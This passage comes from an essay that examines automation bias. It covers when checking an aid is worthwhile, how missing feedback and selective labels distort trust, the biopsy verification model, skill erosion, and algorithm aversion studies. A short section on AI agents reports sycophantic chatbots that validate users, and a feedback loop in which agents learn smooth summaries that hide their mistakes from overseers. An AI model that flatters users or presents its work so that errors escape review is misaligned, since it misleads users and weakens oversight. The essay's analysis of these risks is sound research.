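Even an aid that identifies every severely ill patient without error could do harm here. Under the paper's entropy measure of effort (with natural logarithms), a doctor without the aid would treat about 86% of the severely ill, 44% of the low-risk patients and just over 1% of those whom treatment harms, for a total of about 36 points. With the aid, the doctor treats all 10 severely ill patients but examines no one else. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and the possible gain from finding the others no longer justifies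 the effort of examining them. The low-risk patients therefore go untreated, and the total falls to 30 points.

The patients have lost 6 points, even though the aid gave no wrong advice and the doctor reasoned perfectly. The doctor is better off, because the effort saved is worth about 24 points.

### Errors that other people pay for

The checking rule does not specify whose losses to count. Suppose a benefits officer can check an automated assessment in 5 minutes, the assessment has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors. An uncaught error creates 20 minutes of paperwork for the officer and a loss equivalent to 400 minutes for the claimant. If only the officer's time counts, the check is not worthwhile, because it saves an average of 1.6 minutes and takes 5. Including the claimant's loss raises the average saving to 33.6 minutes, which makes the check easily worthwhile.

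Defenders of the view can accept this and still deny that the officer is biased. The officer has correctly judged the aid and the consequences of relying on it, but has little reason to care about the most serious consequence. The fault then lies with whoever set the officer's incentives, or with the officer's conscience, and a lesson about automation bias would not help. This reply explains the cause correctly, but it does not make the outcome acceptable. An employer who hears that staff rely on an aid "rationally" should ask whose interests that reliance serves.

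An incentive to ignore other people's losses also can't explain why people would accept losses of their own. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Klingbeil and others (2024) in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, with bad consequences for themselves as well as for others.

### Contrary evidence in plain sight

The rule concerns the decision to look for evidence. Once a person has seen a gauge that contradicts the aid, they have already made the effort to check, and ignoring the gauge saves no effort. The effort of checking therefore doesn't justify following the aid anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of automation bias.

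An operator can still be right to side with the aid if the other source is less reliable. Suppose that an aid and a gauge each give one of two possible answers, that they make mistakes independently, and that the aid is right 95% of the time. If the gauge is right 99% of the time, then when the two disagree there is about an 84% chance that the gauge is correct. If the gauge is right only 90% of the time, there is about a 68% chance that the aid is correct, so a sensible operator follows the aid. An observer who later learns that the aid was wrong would think the operator had ignored plain evidence, even though the operator had weighed it correctly.

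This defence is not open to Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges never failed.

Defenders can also reply that the person may not have noticed evidence that is obvious to the experimenter. Reading a number on a crowded panel takes attention too, so a person might sensibly fail to notice it. That is plausible for a busy pilot. But if researchers can decide after the fact how much attention noticing would have taken, they can describe any oversight as optimal. The reply is useful only if they measure that attention separately, for instance by seeing how much performance on the other tasks drops when people do attend to the panel.

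### Wrong beliefs about the error rate

A person can apply the rule correctly and still check far too little if they underestimate the aid's error rate. In the earlier illustration, someone who believes that the aid errs 5% of the time will not check. If the true rate is 10%, not checking loses an average of 3 minutes per case. Someone who believes the rate is 10% when it is actually 5% will check unnecessarily, which wastes an average of 1 minute per case.

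*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal benchmark for appropriate reliance that separates wrong beliefs about an AI's accuracy from wrong choices given those beliefs. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues seem to show wrong beliefs. Skitka's students seem more to have made wrong choices, because they underrated the monitor and so, under the rule, should have checked it more.

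Defenders reply that people cannot be faulted for lacking a number they were never given. Someone who has used an aid for months without noticing a problem has some reason to think it reliable, and acting on that belief is not a failure of reasoning. The strength of that reason depends on whether they would have noticed a problem. A clerk who checks 200 suggestions against later outcomes and finds no errors has strong evidence that the aid is reliable, while one who accepts 200 suggestions and never learns the outcomes has almost none, though both may feel equally sure.

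## The view that users lack the chance to learn when the aid is wrong

On another view, over-reliance lasts because most users don't learn the outcomes and so seldom see the aid fail. They would rely on it less if they did. Without news of the aid's mistakes, even an attentive, sensible person will go on relying on it as before.

The lack of feedback is a better explanation for why over-reliance persists than for why it starts. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people repeated the AI's wrong answers within six questions, before they had any experience of its accuracy, so their confidence in it must have come from elsewhere. The view fits the many jobs that have no gauge showing the correct answer, but it doesn't fit Skitka's students, who could read that answer off their gauges whenever they looked.

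### How the correct answer stays hidden

Sometimes users never see the correct answer. For example, a tenant writes to a landlord abroad with a translation app, gets a friendly reply and never finds out that one of the translated sentences was rude.

In other cases, users find out whether the aid was right too late for it to be of much use. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples. Someone who chooses a pension fund on an app's advice may need thirty years to judge that advice, and by then the company will probably have replaced the app.

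Even a prompt outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because other things also affected it. A gardener who follows an app's feeding schedule and loses the tomatoes in a wet summer may not know whether the schedule was at fault. The problem is harder in hospitals. When software warns of a dangerous infection and the patient stays well after antibiotics, the doctor can't tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked.

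Many decisions reveal only the outcome of the option chosen. A driver who takes the route an app recommends learns how long it took, but not how long another route would have taken. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees how well people do the job only if it hires them.

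Suppose software recommends 20 of 100 applicants and a manager hires those 20. Fifteen do well, so the manager sees that 75% of the recommendations were right. If 30 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, the software was right about only 65 of the 100. But the manager would see the same 75% however many of the 80 rejections were right.

### What a few visible errors do to a belief

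A simple calculation shows how much a user can learn from outcomes. The numbers are only an illustration. A user expects an aid to be right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten past cases, nine right and one wrong. Each outcome the user sees then joins the tally:

expected accuracy = (9 + right answers seen) / (10 + outcomes seen).

If the user sees the aid make errors in the next four cases, the estimate falls to 9/14, or 64%, but if the user never sees those outcomes, it stays at 90%. If the user's initial belief carried as much weight as 100 past cases, seeing the four errors would lower the estimate only to 87%, so people who start out very sure need much more feedback to lower their estimate by the same amount.

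The estimate can rise even while the aid is making errors. Suppose the user accepts 40 answers, four of them wrong, and, like the clerk, mistakes the lack of complaints for evidence that all 40 were right. The tally is now 49 out of 50, and the user expects 98% accuracy.

Hidden outcomes also complicate the rule for when a check is worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, checking was worthwhile only if the aid was wrong more than 6.25% of the time, so someone who believes the error rate is 5% doesn't check. If checking is the only way to discover errors, that person will never see evidence of a higher rate, even if the true rate is 10%.

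One visible error could break this pattern. If the 5% belief carries as much weight as twenty past cases, a single error raises it to 2/21, or 9.5%, and checking becomes worthwhile. With a true error rate of 10%, twenty trial checks would find at least one error about 81% of the time. If the aid really is wrong only 5% of the time, the trial wastes about 20 minutes. A person with thousands of cases ahead should therefore make some checks that take more time than they save, because they might show that the aid is wrong more often than believed. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, so anyone who follows it and uses the aid for long will check too little.

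Users can also learn how often the aid is wrong more easily than they can learn when it is wrong. Take the aid that errs in 32% of the unusual tenth of cases and 2% of the rest. A user who sees the outcomes of 200 cases can expect about six errors among the 20 unusual ones and about four among the other 180, which is a noticeable pattern. A user who sees only one in ten of those outcomes can expect a single error, which is too few to show a pattern.

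On this view, people should tell good aids from bad ones once they see the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants did so only when they were shown those answers.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who can't see outcomes can still compare the aid's answers with their own. If the answers repeatedly differ on questions they know well, they have some reason to doubt the aid. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people adapted to the quality of human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

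For yes-or-no questions, a short formula shows how much agreement can reveal. Suppose the user is right with probability *h* and the aid with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the user gets wrong. The two agree if both are right, which has probability *ha*. They also agree if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Together:

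agreement rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) = (2*h* − 1)*a* + (1 − *h*).

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate aid on 74% of questions, and with a 60% accurate aid on 56%. Agreement therefore still distinguishes the good aid from the poor one, but the difference is 18 percentage points instead of 30. A user who sees only agreement needs three to four times as many cases to tell the two apart with the same certainty as someone who sees the correct answers.

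If *h* is 0.5, the first term disappears and the agreement rate is 50% whatever the aid's accuracy, so users who are guessing learn nothing about the aid from how often they agree with it. Users who do worse than chance, as people can on questions with a tempting wrong answer, will agree more often with the less accurate aid.

The formula also requires users to know their own accuracy. Suppose a user who is right 80% of the time believes they are right 95% of the time. If this user saw 74% agreement with the good aid, they would estimate its accuracy at about 77% instead of 90%. Overconfident people will tend to underrate good aids in this way because they blame the aid for disagreements caused by their own errors.

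Shared errors have the opposite effect. A user answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. An aid answers 60 correctly, and its 40 errors include all 20 of the user's. They agree on 80 questions, the 60 that both get right and the 20 that both get wrong. The 90% accurate aid with independent errors agrees with the user on only 74, so a user who judges aids by agreement will prefer the less accurate one.

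Language models may be especially likely to break the assumption of independence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that sycophantic chatbots validate users more often than people judging the same situations do. A chatbot that always repeated the user's opinion would reach 100% agreement regardless of its accuracy. If people see the aid's answer before forming their own, agreement also partly measures the aid's influence on them.

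### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. They asked online workers to predict whether a participant in a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, given 22 pieces of information about the pair. The workers answered, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The model's predictions were artificial, which let the researchers control how often it agreed with people and how often it was right.

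The first experiment gave its 301 participants no feedback. They began with 20 cases on which most people in a pilot study had given the same answer and felt confident about it. That popular answer was wrong in six cases. One model gave the popular answer every time, a second 70% of the time and a third 40% of the time. All three were right in exactly 14 cases, because the researchers made each model contradict as many correct popular answers as wrong ones.

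All participants then saw the same ten harder cases with the same model predictions. Those whose model had agreed with them most often were more willing to switch to its answer than those whose model had agreed least, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate and more competent. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

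Participants thus relied on a cue that contained no information about accuracy, but this doesn't establish that they relied on the model too much. The model was right in seven of the ten later cases, and the researchers had chosen those cases because people felt unsure of their own answers, so following it more closely may well have improved the results. The experiment does show that people relied more on a model that shared their opinions, and they would presumably have done the same with a much less accurate one.

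A second experiment, with 466 participants, added a single piece of feedback. After the first 20 cases, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on them, either 50% or 80%, but not which answers had been wrong. Those who saw the higher figure relied more on the model. With this feedback, agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own.

Unexpectedly, among participants who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to rely on it slightly less, although the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. The agreement formula supports this reading, because it can also estimate a person's accuracy from the model's. If a person knows that a model is 80% accurate and agrees with it half the time, the formula implies that the person is guessing.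 Agreement on 80% of cases would imply that the person is always right.

The last experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance if people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may not become wary when a model contradicts something they do know. The evidence is weaker than in the other experiments because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups' agreement rates comparable.

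### A doctor who may never find out

Missing outcomes do more harm when the decision itself affects whether the outcome is seen. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this situation mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, using the decision whether to perform a biopsy as their example.

A doctor supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she starts with some belief about which. For each patient, she forms her own opinion, looks at the machine's recommendation and does the biopsy if the two together make disease likely enough. She would defer to a machine she knew was better and overrule one she knew was worse.

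A biopsy shows the doctor whether the machine was right, and she updates her belief. Without one, she doesn't learn whether the patient was ill, and her belief doesn't change. The paper calls this "verification bias". *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) connects it to selective labels, but describes it as seeing whether the AI was correct only after following its advice. In the original model, feedback depends on whether the doctor acts. She finds out whether the machine was right if she overrules it and does a biopsy, but not if she follows its advice to do nothing.

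An example with invented numbers shows how the doctor's learning goes wrong. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine flags 70% and 30%. The doctor has the better machine and currently follows it. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill.

The machine flags 45 of the ill patients and 95 of the healthy ones, so she does 140 biopsies, 95 of which find nothing. A false alarm is three times as likely from the worse machine as from the better one, while a correct alarm is only about 1.3 times as likely from the better one. The 95 false alarms easily outweigh the 45 correct ones, and she comes to believe that she has the worse machine. The machine also correctly cleared 855 healthy patients, but she did no biopsies on them and so doesn't count them in its favour.

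Once her confidence in the machine has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own judgement and does biopsies on the patients she suspects. For each patient, she can compare the result with the machine's recommendation, whether it was for or against a biopsy. This is a fair test, so her confidence recovers. She starts to follow the machine again, the false alarms return, and the cycle repeats without end.

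The opposite error can occur if most patients are ill. Suppose the doctor has the worse machine and 800 of 1,000 patients are ill. If she follows the machine, she does 620 biopsies and finds disease in 560. About nine in ten biopsies confirm the machine's result, but she doesn't see the 240 ill patients it missed. She may permanently conclude that this is the better machine, or a run of wrong results early on may lead her to realise that it is the worse one.

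The proofs by de Véricourt and Gurkan give exact thresholds for these results. For the machines in this illustration, they work out as follows:

| The machine is | Under 33% of patients ill | 33% to 65% ill | Over 65% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the doctor | She wavers forever | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Worse than the doctor | She learns the truth | She learns the truth | She may settle on the wrong belief |

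Missing feedback can therefore preserve either kind of error. The doctor who wavers has the better machine but keeps overruling it, so her under-reliance lasts. In the model, she neither dislikes machines nor holds them to a stricter standard, though an observer might call her behavior algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers teach, stresses in its account of the work that someone who regularly overrides an algorithm may not have had the chance to learn how good it is.

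The researchers also examined a doctor who mistrusts the machine, meaning that she gives extra weight to its errors. Enough mistrust protects her from settling on a worse machine. But it can lead her to permanently reject a better one, when without it she would only have wavered or would have learned the truth.

All this is theoretical, and it depends on the missing outcomes and on the assumption that the doctor learns nothing from patients she doesn't biopsy. Those patients do provide evidence. In the first illustration, the better machine flagged 140 of 1,000 patients, whereas the worse one would have flagged about 320, so she could tell them apart by counting the alarms, without doing any biopsies. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who draws every available inference from the unverified cases eventually learns the truth, as does one who sees all the outcomes.

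Missing outcomes alone then don't fully explain the failure, because the doctor must also neglect the indirect evidence. It would be hard to blame a real doctor for this. The doctor in the model knows exactly how accurate each kind of machine would be, how accurate she is herself and how common the disease is. A doctor without those figures could not tell whether 140 alarms was reassuring or worrying.

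### Losing the skill to judge the aid

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's own ability stays fixed. If people get worse at a task because an aid does it for them, they also get worse at noticing the aid's mistakes. Under the agreement formula, a user who is 80% accurate agrees with a 90% accurate aid 18 percentage points more often than with a 60% accurate one. If the user's accuracy falls to 60%, the difference shrinks to 6 points, and at 50% it disappears.

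An aid may keep people from learning even if it gives them the best possible help with each case. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model in which an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor runs and the doctor interprets the results. The doctor may give some tests too much or too little weight, and corrects a test's weight only by using that test.

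In their example, the correct weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor thus greatly overrates the most informative test. Leaving a test out adds the square of its correct weight to the average squared error of the doctor's predictions. Including it adds the square of the doctor's mistake about the weight. For the first test, that means 0.09 if the doctor doesn't run it and 0.25 if the doctor runs it and misreads it, so an algorithm that cares only about the present patient will leave it out. If the doctor is a fast learner who needs only one use to learn a test's correct weight, the errors are:

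| Tests the algorithm selects | First patient | Each later patient | Total for two patients | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Second and third only | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |

From the third patient on, the doctor who ran all the tests is ahead. The algorithm's careful choices keep the other doctor from ever learning to read the best test. Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm should select more informative tests the more weight it gives to future decisions and the more efficiently the person learns. In an emergency, it may be right to stay with the tests the doctor already understands.

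The model assumes that beliefs improve with use, without specifying what feedback the doctor receives. If doctors never found out how their patients fared, running the difficult test would add errors without teaching them anything. So the trade-off between helping people now and letting them learn exists only where they can learn from what they do.

People may learn little from correct answers they haven't tried to work out. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge for themselves by checking answers, and that they have less reason to check an assistant they have always found to be right. They might therefore learn less from it than from one known to err, even if a correct explanation followed every answer. The paper calls this the "accuracy paradox". If so, giving people the correct answers would not be enough to preserve their skill.

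Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Developers commonly rely on users to supervise the agent and approve its actions. But the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, and many users end up approving requests without paying close attention.

The paper's central claim is that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Supervisors need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, but they do less and less of it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system becomes more capable, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in. Beginners are worse off than experts because they may never acquire the skill.

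Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could affect the agents. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries. Users would then see even less of what went wrong. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Missing feedback is another reason for doubt. People could learn which search results to trust because they opened the pages and often found out whether the information was good. They will not learn much from more time with an agent if they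 don't see its mistakes.

There is little direct evidence that people lose skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws partly on developers' own accounts and on a study of brain connectivity during essay writing. That study did not test anyone's ability to oversee an agent. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured how clinicians performed without AI after a period of using it.

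That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the study counted only procedures done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

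The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and some may instead have been paying less attention when the software was off.

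If the doctors' skill did decline, so that they now find fewer growths without the software, they have good reason to rely on it more than before. The same level of reliance therefore looks less excessive when measured against the best result they can now achieve, although the patients they examine without the software are worse off.

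## The view that people have no general leaning towards machines

Most of the experiments described so far compare people who have an aid with people who have none. They show that wrong advice leads to errors, but not that it matters whether the advice comes from a machine. Wrong advice from a colleague might do just as much harm. On the fourth view, the source often doesn't matter, and the term "automation bias" wrongly suggests that people consistently lean towards machines.

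Experimenters can test for a general leaning towards machines by giving everyone the same advice, but telling some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. If people have this leaning, the first group should rely on the advice more, whatever the task. Researchers have made this comparison with statistical forecasts, military target identification and, more recently, language models. Some found no difference, some found a preference for algorithms, and others found a preference for people.

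### Predictions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments of this kind on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. In the first, participants made a decision about schoolteachers using a prediction of how well each would perform, which contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second, and a second experiment gave the same result. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and those told that the prediction came from an algorithm followed it less.

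Participants could see the contrary evidence, so these experiments test only the strong form of automation bias, in which people follow an aid against evidence they know about. The experiments do not show whether people look for such evidence less often when the advice comes from a machine.

The second experiment also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and disregarding it when it doesn't. They varied the teachers' ethnic background and found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

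The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence, so only one of the two experiments that tested for it found it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to check childcare benefits. That is plausible, but the scandal could equally explain why they followed the algorithm less than the expert. If so, civil servants elsewhere might be less cautious about algorithms.

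Selective adherence can do harm even if people have no general leaning towards machines and the aid treats both groups alike. Suppose an aid wrongly predicts poor performance for 50 minority teachers and 50 majority teachers. If managers follow 70% of these predictions for the minority and 50% for the majority, the mistake harms 35 minority teachers and 25 majority teachers. The managers follow 60% of the predictions overall, and they might follow 60% of a human expert's predictions too, so an experimenter who compared only the averages would miss the difference between the groups.

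### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The idea that people resist algorithms long predates its current name, which comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a paper reporting five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used real applications to forecast how well students on a business degree had done. Before the main task, each participant saw how a statistical model had performed on 15 students, how their own forecasts had performed, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

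The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, saw it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

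Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in this work who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human forecasts. The aversion was therefore a reaction to visible errors, although later writers often cite the work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Participants who saw the errors abandoned a model that would have earned them more, which complicates the view that people over-rely on aids because they never see the errors.

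Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference. In one of their experiments, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same figure, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and only one pound too low. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from past participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

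weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 had moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their first guess and the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was also 0.45 among participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected participants to prefer the human advice.

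The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between a model and their own judgement, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly compared a machine adviser with a human one. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from other people, so someone who prefers their own forecast to a model's may prefer it to anyone's. When Logg and colleagues asked participants to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

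This can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also ran a study in which participants chose between the model and another participant. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were again less likely to choose it.

### When people prefer a machine's advice

Later work has tried to establish when to expect each preference, and the task seems to matter a good deal. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps and millions of Americans use dating sites that match them by algorithm, but that people are reluctant to let algorithms make medical decisions or decide matters that seem subjective. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) gives one reason: people think algorithms overlook individual circumstances. But Logg's participants preferred the algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, which seems a very subjective task.

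People's reluctance to rely on machines in medicine may depend partly on what they know about the machine's performance. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed experiments from which Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had concluded that people always prefer a human provider. Participants preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

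People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they use a model. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants could earn a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within five. Those with the easier target chose the model less often. They had more confidence in themselves than the others did, but no less in the model. Expertise may have a similar effect. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this reduced their accuracy, much as some radiologists lose accuracy by giving AI too little weight.

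A person's leaning could also change as they gain experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them an aircraft identification task with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to feel competent but too little to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

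The upper end of that curve is weak evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered the questions that tested knowledge of AI. A high score for "background" therefore mostly reflected familiarity and use. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that an individual's reliance would rise and then level off as they learned more.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

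In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

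Kahn and colleagues counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias and failing to adopt its right answer as algorithm aversion. They used only the five easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Easier trials with AI advice | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
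| Rejected correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The coding makes it unsafe to conclude from these figures that people are much more averse to algorithms than biased towards them.

The totals in the table roughly match the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates of automation bias roughly doubled, to 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The "aversion" figures also seem to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice. These people had no reason to change their answer, so keeping it does not show whether they distrusted the AI.

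Even without this problem, the comparison would mostly measure how firmly people hold to their first answers. Someone who switches in 20% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, accepts 20% of the wrong advice and rejects 80% of the right advice. Under this coding, anyone who switches in fewer than half of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will look more averse than biased.

Ignoring this adviser altogether would not have been a mistake either. Its advice was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, although the participants didn't know this. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice trials, and at that accuracy they would have done best by never switching. The public had identified only 52% correctly, so they had little accuracy to lose by following the advice. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public after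 the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so this difference in skill doesn't seem to fully explain why the public switched more.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had more time to become familiar with AI and its mistakes.

A better test of a general leaning is whether participants treated the AI differently from the human analyst. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases with an AI adviser and 11.1% with a human one. The cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the small differences between advisers are more informative than the rates themselves. The adviser's training mattered more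 to the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

But a sample of 702 could easily miss a difference of one percentage point. Kahn and colleagues report that the differences between types of adviser were significant in the full public sample, which also included people of other ages and education levels. The evidence is therefore consistent with a slight general preference for machines, but not a large one.

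The experiment could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice gave one answer and moved on.

### Crowd workers with little at stake

If people have no fixed leaning, the amount of automation bias that researchers find should depend on whom they study and what tasks they set. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) looked at this in research on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations or show how they work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not.

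Five of the studies that found it had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short online tasks. The tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, had nothing to do with the workers' own lives. In two more, the participants had relevant expertise but did a task unlike their normal work. Ziadeh and Knoche found much weaker evidence of the bias in three studies that gave experts a realistic task, and all four studies that found no bias had experts doing suitable tasks. (These subgroups add up to ten studies with the bias, not nine, so the survey must have counted one of them twice or miscounted.)

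Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in this literature could come from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly. Someone paid by the task earns more by finishing quickly, and accepting the AI's answer is faster than checking it. This explanation is similar to the view that people rely on the aid to save effort, but it adds that their willingness to make an effort depends on the setting.

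But apart from the difference in motivation, crowd workers know less about the subject than experts do, so they are less able to recognise a bad recommendation even if they try. In most of the studies that found the bias, participants also had to make predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgements about the present. Thirteen studies are too few to separate these influences. A study with few experts might also fail to detect a bias that exists.

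The film and emissions experiments varied the stakes directly and gave the explanation only modest support. The general practitioners in Goddard's study also gave up many correct answers, although they were doing a version of their own job.

### Relying too much on people as well

Those who think automation bias is real have a good reply to the comparisons with human advisers, which is that people can rely too much on an aid even if they would rely just as much on a person. Horowitz and Kahn define the bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies, without reference to human advisers.

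Suppose someone answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and gets advice from a machine that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Out of 100 questions, the person will be right and the advice wrong on 32, and the reverse will be true on 12. If the person follows the advice in half of these disagreements, they lose 16 correct answers and gain 6, so their score falls from 80 to 70. They might do the same with an equally poor human adviser. An experimenter who compared the two would find no leaning towards machines, though the person relied too much on both.

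People can also prefer a machine and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that people should generally give a single random person's estimate a weight of about 0.5. The advice about the photograph deserved far more weight because it was the average of 415 guesses. Participants who thought it came from an algorithm gave it more weight than the others did, but still only 0.45.

Comparing how people respond to a machine and to a person shows whether the machine label changes behaviour. Judging whether people over-rely on the machine also requires knowing how accurate the person and the aid are. Critics can accept this and still object to the term "automation bias". If people defer equally to machines and colleagues, the fault is a general tendency to follow advice too readily, and warnings about computers in particular may not address it.

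People who defer equally to machines and to other people can still make more errors with machines, because they see machine advice more often. A clerk might ask a colleague about one case in 20 but see a software suggestion on every case. If both sources are wrong equally often and the clerk is equally ready to believe them, the clerk will accept about 20 times as many wrong answers from the software.

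## When reliance patterns show a bias and when they do not

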